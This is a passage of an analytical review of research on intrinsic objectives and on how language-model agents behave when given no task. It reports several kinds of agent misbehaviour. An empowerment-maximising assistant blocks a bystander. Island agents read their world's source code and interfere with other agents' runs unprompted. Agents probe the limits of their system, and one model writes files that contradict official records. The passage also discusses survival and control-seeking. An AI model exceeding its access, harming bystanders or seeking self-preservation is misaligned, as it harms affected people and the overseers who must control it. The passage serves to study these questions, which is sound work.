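| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Maximising empowerment was clearly better for the bystander than inferring goals when the assistant could move any box, and the gap was widest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing offered less benefit. In the first two rows, the differences between the objectives are small enough to be due to chance.

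By the paper's definition, any fall in the bystander's empowerment counts, however slight, so an assistant whose side effects were as likely to help as to harm would score about 50 per cent. The rates in the middle column therefore do not show that empowering a user usually reduces a bystander's control. The figures also compare the assistant with one that acted at random, not with having no assistant. The program that generated the layouts surrounded the user with boxes while trying to keep the bystander's route clear, which gave the user more to gain from help and the bystander more to lose.

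The researchers' method of estimating empowerment is also limited. From each state, they let one person take a given action, then let everybody, including the assistant, move at random until three steps had passed in total. This method detects a box in the bystander's way, but it would largely miss an assistant that waits for the bystander to act and then undoes the result, like the one in the lift.

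The recordings show how the harm happened in the worst layouts. An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull built a narrow passage out of boxes and waited inside it, though not in every training run. In another layout, the bystander began behind a box in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it had no reason to because the user's goal never appeared there. All three assistants were stable, or at least undisruptive, but they left the bystander stuck.

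A possible remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, in which a person had to collect a key before reaching a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, far more often than in the main experiment. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

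Equal weights are only one choice, and the formula doesn't determine which weights are right. Shah and colleagues tried the opposite extreme in a flock of 100 agents, 99 of which maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the flock, while the others lined up with each other and gave up their freedom of direction. An assistant that serves one user lies somewhere between that flock and the joint objective. Moving it towards the joint objective gets harder as more people share the space, because the assistant needs to know what actions each person could take before it can count their control.

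## What language-model agents do without a task

Unlike the agents described so far, many AI agents in use today contain no designer-specified quantity to maximise or minimise. They run on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. A surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file. If this program keeps prompting the model when nobody has assigned a task, something other than a task or a specified quantity must determine what the agent does.

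### Why the theory may not carry over

Developers first train a language model to predict human text. This training lowers the model's average surprise at the next word, which is the same quantity that a surprise minimiser keeps low. But the text is fixed in advance, so the model can reduce its surprise only by predicting better, while the agent that Berseth and colleagues built could also make its world more predictable. Developers then usually train the model further with rewards, for instance for answers people prefer or tasks it completes. This training normally stops once the model runs as an agent, and nothing in the model's design calculates which action would bring the least surprise or the most control in the long run.

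The resemblance to MOP is just as shallow. A language model picks words at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If one word has a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2, the model picks the alternative one time in five at a temperature of 1, and about once in a thousand at a temperature of 0.2. MOP uses the same kind of softmax rule, but its probabilities depend on how much future variety each action leaves open, while a language model's depend on how training has taught it to continue text.

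An agent without a task still has the dispositions it learned in training. "Do what you want" is itself an instruction, and human writing contains many examples of what people and fictional machines do when they are set free. A model that was rewarded for finishing tasks may respond by inventing a task.

The theory is still worth trying on these agents for two reasons. Training may have left a model with a goal that nobody specified, and the argument about unknown goals and power-seeking covers that case. A model may also behave as if it followed an intrinsic objective without calculating one, because it imitates people who are curious or who like routine. In that case the theory can still make predictions, but they need testing against what the agents do. The version of active inference in which "preferred" means "usual" can't be tested this way, because it would count any habit of a language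 model as a preference.

### Projects, self-experiments and philosophy

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from four companies three times each. The prompt gave the agent no external task and let it do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final response in one cycle became a private note to itself for the next. The agent could store entries in a permanent memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not normally start conversations. It had no other way to affect the outside world and could not run code.

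Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Theorised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one of the o3 runs, the agent chose to study ant colonies and came up with a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave trails that repel other ants. It wrote a program to test the idea and, since it could not run the program, worked through it by hand and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. It began by rereading its notes instead, and decided to predict only the type of action in future. An Opus agent started with the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank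 has been replaced, and went on to theories of consciousness.

None of the 18 agents became inactive, but the set-up gave them little chance to. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose proactively what to explore. The program running the agents started a new cycle after every response, so an agent could not end the run. The program could also warn an agent whose reflections were becoming too similar, although this rarely happened within ten cycles.

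The operator may also have influenced the agents. Opus sent an average of 7.7 messages per run and Sonnet 8.3, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5 and 0.7 for o3. When the Opus agent applied a theorem from mathematical logic to itself, the operator questioned the connection, and the agent turned to scientific theories instead. The operator told the Gemini agent that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. Models that wrote about themselves tended to have more contact with someone interested in what they wrote, but the results cannot show which caused the other.

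Three runs per model suggest that models differ, but do not establish that any model always behaves in one way. If every run were equally likely to follow any of the three patterns, the chance that three or more models would each repeat one pattern in all three runs would be about 2 per cent. But a model that built projects in 70 per cent of runs would do so three times in a row about a third of the time. Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which tends to make repeated runs more alike, though Grok 4 followed a different pattern each time at a temperature of 0.

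Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and to differences between the models, not to genuine self-awareness. The agents' own explanations are weak evidence against this. The Gemini agent defined curiosity as an internal drive to reduce uncertainty by seeking new information, which is close to the definition of information gain in active inference. But a model can reproduce a definition from its training text without following it. *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) describes a later experiment in which four models attempted an impossible task and rated how unpleasant it was on a seven-point scale. Some could use a tool that claimed to restore their equilibrium but did nothing. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it, while a tool with a neutral description had little effect. Because the ratings changed with the wording of a useless tool's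 description, such reports cannot establish which objective, if any, an agent follows.

### Reading files and producing nothing

Most agents are far less productive when the prompt is less encouraging and they can stop. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten models in four simulated public-service offices and in an almost empty set of folders. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and many are small. The researchers used three open-ended prompts, one of which was just "Do what you want." Agents could list, read and write files, create folders, run simple programs or end the run. Runs could last up to 50 turns in the offices and 100 in the almost empty folders, but comparisons between the two use only the first 50.

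Agents produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent of the 1,800 open-ended office runs, compared with 16.0 per cent of runs in the almost empty folders, a difference that could be due to chance. In 80.3 per cent of the office runs, the agent reached the turn or time limit without writing anything. Kozachek and Srivastava call these runs "idle", but the agents kept looking through the files. An average office run included almost 18 turns of rereading files.

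The models differed widely. Gemma 3 12B never produced anything. Apertus 8B produced something in 90 per cent of its office runs, but in more than half of all its runs it wrote only generic filler. In one run, Llama 3.1 8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders and wrote the same nearly empty file three times. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once and finished on the ninth turn. The same model had filled all ten cycles in each of Szeider's runs, where it could talk to an operator and had no way to finish.

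The environment also affected output, but the direction varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32.2 per cent of runs in the offices and 10.7 per cent in the empty folders, while Llama did so in 33.9 per cent of runs in the offices and 49.3 per cent in the empty folders. The order of the models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. Knowing which model runs an agent therefore helps predict how much the agent will produce, even in an unfamiliar environment.

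The idle runs fit the view that agents settle, since nothing in these offices changed unless the agent changed it, and a surprise minimiser would have little to do there. But the idling could also come from training, because an assistant trained to respond to requests would wait for one even if it were indifferent to surprise. In 32.4 per cent of the open-ended office runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, and it had no action for asking a person. When the researchers instead asked for a short summary of the files, 86 per cent of runs produced something.

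Some commercial and experimental systems avoid this kind of inactivity by specifying what the agent should do when its user is away. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work after the user has been away for 30 minutes. It receives no explicit task but chooses from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, and its policy excludes payments, publishing and destructive changes to the system. Its behaviour is better evidence about those routines than about what the underlying model would do without them.

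### Thirty hours on an island

The most active task-free agents so far come from an experiment with newer models. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They ran 13 agents on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours each. Every hour, they cleared each agent's conversation and reset the island, but the agent kept its notes and any programs it had written.

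The agents built towers, climbed, drew figures with the cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. They also ran experiments. Almost all of them found that throwing the rock hard enough created new cubes, and six found that an object flew much higher if they threw it while jumping, which Cloos and colleagues had not known their simulator allowed. These discoveries were useful when the researchers later asked the agents to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point. Experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 there, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island.

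The researchers had given these agents a file describing them as naturally curious and easily bored. To test its influence, they ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is better evidence than Szeider's that an exploratory prompt does not fully explain the agents' behavior, but the agents still received some hints. Their template for notes had fields for techniques, hypotheses, and what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, and an agent that fills in such a template is likely to run some experiments.

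The model made a larger difference. Five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 also had the curiosity file, but they took up far fewer activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their notes. Each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.

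Even the Opus agents needed help to stay active. They often ended their turn, and the system then sent a message asking them not to stop. In trials without the hourly reset, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The experiment therefore shows that these agents stay active when they are restarted every hour. Cloos and colleagues expect the messages and resets to become unnecessary as agents improve.

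Activity also narrowed in individual runs. One agent experimented and played sports for about half its time, then spent hours 15 to 30 laying out patterns, a different one each hour. Another drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions and never climbed anything. Early on, it had wrongly noted that jumping was useless for climbing, and the error stayed in its notes and discouraged it from trying again. An observer might have mistaken the effect of this error for a preference for staying on the ground.

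### How an agent can settle without preferring to

Other agents without a task repeat themselves because they don't keep track of what they have done. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and instructed it to propose its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in training data. Sometimes it did not record that it had finished a task, and proposed the same one in the next run. Storing each task with the action and the outcome gave the most varied tasks. The agent explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often kept rereading the same ones. These are informal observations of one small model, but they show that better notes can reduce repetition without changing the objective.

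An agent's record of its past can also make it repeat itself, because the model continues the text it is given. Suppose an agent's notes mention ten activities once each, including drawing, and it picks an activity with a probability proportional to the number of mentions. It starts with a one in ten chance of drawing. If it draws five times and records each one, six of the 15 mentions are now about drawing, so the chance rises to four in ten. This resembles the surprise minimiser's preference for states that match its record, but the agent isn't planning to make its future predictable, so it wouldn't go through a surprising state to reach a predictable one.

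*What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, a December 2025 blog post by Strix, an assistant program that runs on Claude, describes several tests of repetition. Each model received an open-ended prompt and produced 30 outputs with little or no new input. By the post's measure of repetition, GPT-4o-mini collapsed in 47 per cent of its outputs. It often proposed things to explore but explored none of them. Adding an identity description reduced the rate to 34 per cent in one test, but other identities left it at 47 to 49 per cent and mainly changed what the model repeated.

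Strix also measured how similar consecutive outputs were, on a scale where 1 means they used the same words in the same proportions. The score was 1.0 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.89 for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.24 for Qwen3-Next-80B. The post attributes Qwen's low score to its design, which activates only part of the network for each word. This explanation is speculative because the models also differ in their training and the tests were small. The scores do suggest that some models repeat themselves much less than others over 30 outputs.

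### Conversations between copies of a model

When two copies of the same model talk to each other, they also often settle on a subject and a tone. Part of Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes tests of the model, covers what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. According to the card, as quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2025), conversations between copies drifted towards gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual language. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up an early batch of these conversations recalls that essentially all of them moved from consciousness and philosophy to gratitude, and then to something like bliss.

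Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, put the share of such conversations at more than 90 per cent. They mention that this may happen because each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If every reply were 5 per cent warmer than the last, the conversation would be more than four times as warm after 30 replies. A small bias from training could therefore determine how a long conversation ends, even if neither copy prefers that ending.

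Ko and Geiping's own experiments suggest that many models have characteristic end states. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics and represented each reply as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. For every model, the final replies lay closer to each other than to those of the nearest other model. The same pattern appeared when the copies had no side to defend. These agents were given a topic, so the experiment shows that a model's style can settle, but not which topics the model would choose.

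Models other than Claude also reach the bliss state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), conversations between copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual and symbolic phases in the first half and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the phases, which may have affected the result.

It does not appear in every Claude model either. *Section 7* of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, reports that half of the model's conversations with itself centred on uncertainty and 55 per cent ended in coherent loops. The summary's *Overview* adds that these loops were about being unable to end the conversation. The end state changed from one generation of models to the next, as one would expect if it came from training and not from a general tendency of agents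 to seek predictable states.

### Survival and control

None of the agents in Szeider's study tried to keep running past the end of its session or asked for more capabilities. They had only a memory and a message channel, which gave them few ways to gain control. But they could have asked the operator for more tools, and the fact that none did is some evidence against a strong tendency to seek control.

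In early trials on the island, before Cloos and colleagues isolated the agents from the rest of the computer, some agents read the source code of their world unprompted, and some came across other agents' runs and began to interact with them, also unprompted. This may have been ordinary exploration rather than an attempt to gain power, but an agent that enters someone else's work can cause damage either way. Kozachek and Srivastava counted 0.34 attempts per run to test the limits of the system in the offices and 0.87 in the empty folders. Most involved reasoning about blocked software, and few were attempts to escape.

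The widely reported agent incidents of 2026 happened mainly during assigned tasks and evaluations, so they help little in predicting what agents without goals would do.

An agent can also do harm without seeking control. In 13.3 per cent of its open-ended office runs, Claude Sonnet 4 left a file that contradicted the records, for example with a wrong budget figure. If a city or hospital relied on such a file, the mistake could affect residents or patients.

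Evidence about survival is harder to interpret. Most of Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs continued until the limit, although the agent could have chosen to finish on any turn. The lack of a task is a likelier reason than reluctance to stop, because an agent without one has no point at which it is done. When the same models had an explicit task in the offices, they completed it in 83.7 per cent of runs, after an average of 16 turns.

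On the island, an agent that walked off the edge returned to its starting point. One agent could not place the ring around itself, so it got inside by walking off the edge. It lost almost nothing by falling, so its willingness to fall does not show how it would treat permanent death. The agents' careful notes also do not show a drive to preserve themselves, because the prompt told them to keep notes and warned that they would forget anything they did not write down.

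*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) studies this question in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic artificial world in which agents must gather sugar to stay alive. A language model that gathers food there may be trying to avoid death, or it may be continuing a familiar story, since it has read many in which characters fight starvation. One could check this by giving the agent the same energy counter in a world where reaching zero has no consequences. An agent that still protected its energy after learning this would be following the story rather than avoiding death.

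None of the experiments on task-free behaviour described here measured empowerment, but a result from the island shows why an estimate would have to include an agent's notes. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of the cube-making technique from one agent's notes, and the number of five-cube towers it built in an hour fell from six to two on average, although its island and body were unchanged. If the agent could reliably finish with any number of towers from none to its maximum, losing the notes would cut its control over that number from log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

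### What would count against each view

The loops, the rereading and the recurring end states all fit the view that agents settle into predictable states. The behaviour of the Opus agents on the island does not fit the simplest form of that view. Nothing there moved unless they moved it, so agents that only minimised surprise could have stood still from the start, but they experimented. A version in which agents also value information could explain the early experiments as learning, after which the agents should become quiet. The idling in long sessions would support this version if it began once the agents had little left to learn. The hourly resets hide whether it did, and the agent that drew 25 figures in a row was still wrong about jumping at the end, so it still had something to learn.

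A better test would interrupt an agent that has fallen into a loop. A surprise minimiser should try to stop or escape the interruptions. If the agent instead starts writing about each interruption, it is probably just continuing the latest text. The summary of the Mythos Preview card contains a hint of this second behaviour. When someone repeatedly sent the model only "hi", a highly predictable input, it added variety by writing serial stories with recurring characters and milestone ceremonies.

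MOP fits the island results better than the office results. On the island, the Opus agents faced no danger and varied what they did, as an MOP agent would. But in the offices an agent had six kinds of action besides finishing, and an MOP agent that valued them equally would list folders about eight times in 50 turns, whereas Llama did so 36 times. It is also hard to reconcile MOP with some Opus agents sending nothing but full stops for long stretches. An agent's variety would support MOP only if it lasted without restarts and shrank when a mistake became dangerous, and would count against MOP if it stayed the same at the edge of a fatal drop.

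The best evidence for the view that agents seek control is that the island agents discovered and recorded techniques that let them do more. One agent called the rock's ability to make cubes a fundamental change in what it could build. Yet it later spent 15 hours making patterns with the original twelve cubes, while still knowing how to make more. An agent that maximised its control would have had little reason to do that, but an agent with some other goal might have, because it needs only as much control as its goal requires. This makes the argument about unknown goals much harder to refute than the claim that agents pursue control for its own sake. Evidence that agents regularly turned down new abilities that were permanent, clearly described and easy to get would count against both.

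The choice between the closet, the noisy hall and the workshop could also be used to test language models, provided that the agent learns what each room does by acting in it. In the original version, a surprise minimiser chooses the closet, an MOP agent the hall and an empowerment maximiser the workshop. The researcher could swap the rooms' names, or call the workshop a prison and the closet a garden. None of the three objectives depends on what a room is called. If renaming the rooms changed the agent's choice more than changing their contents did, the agent would be following the associations of the words, and none of the three theories would be suited to predicting its choices.
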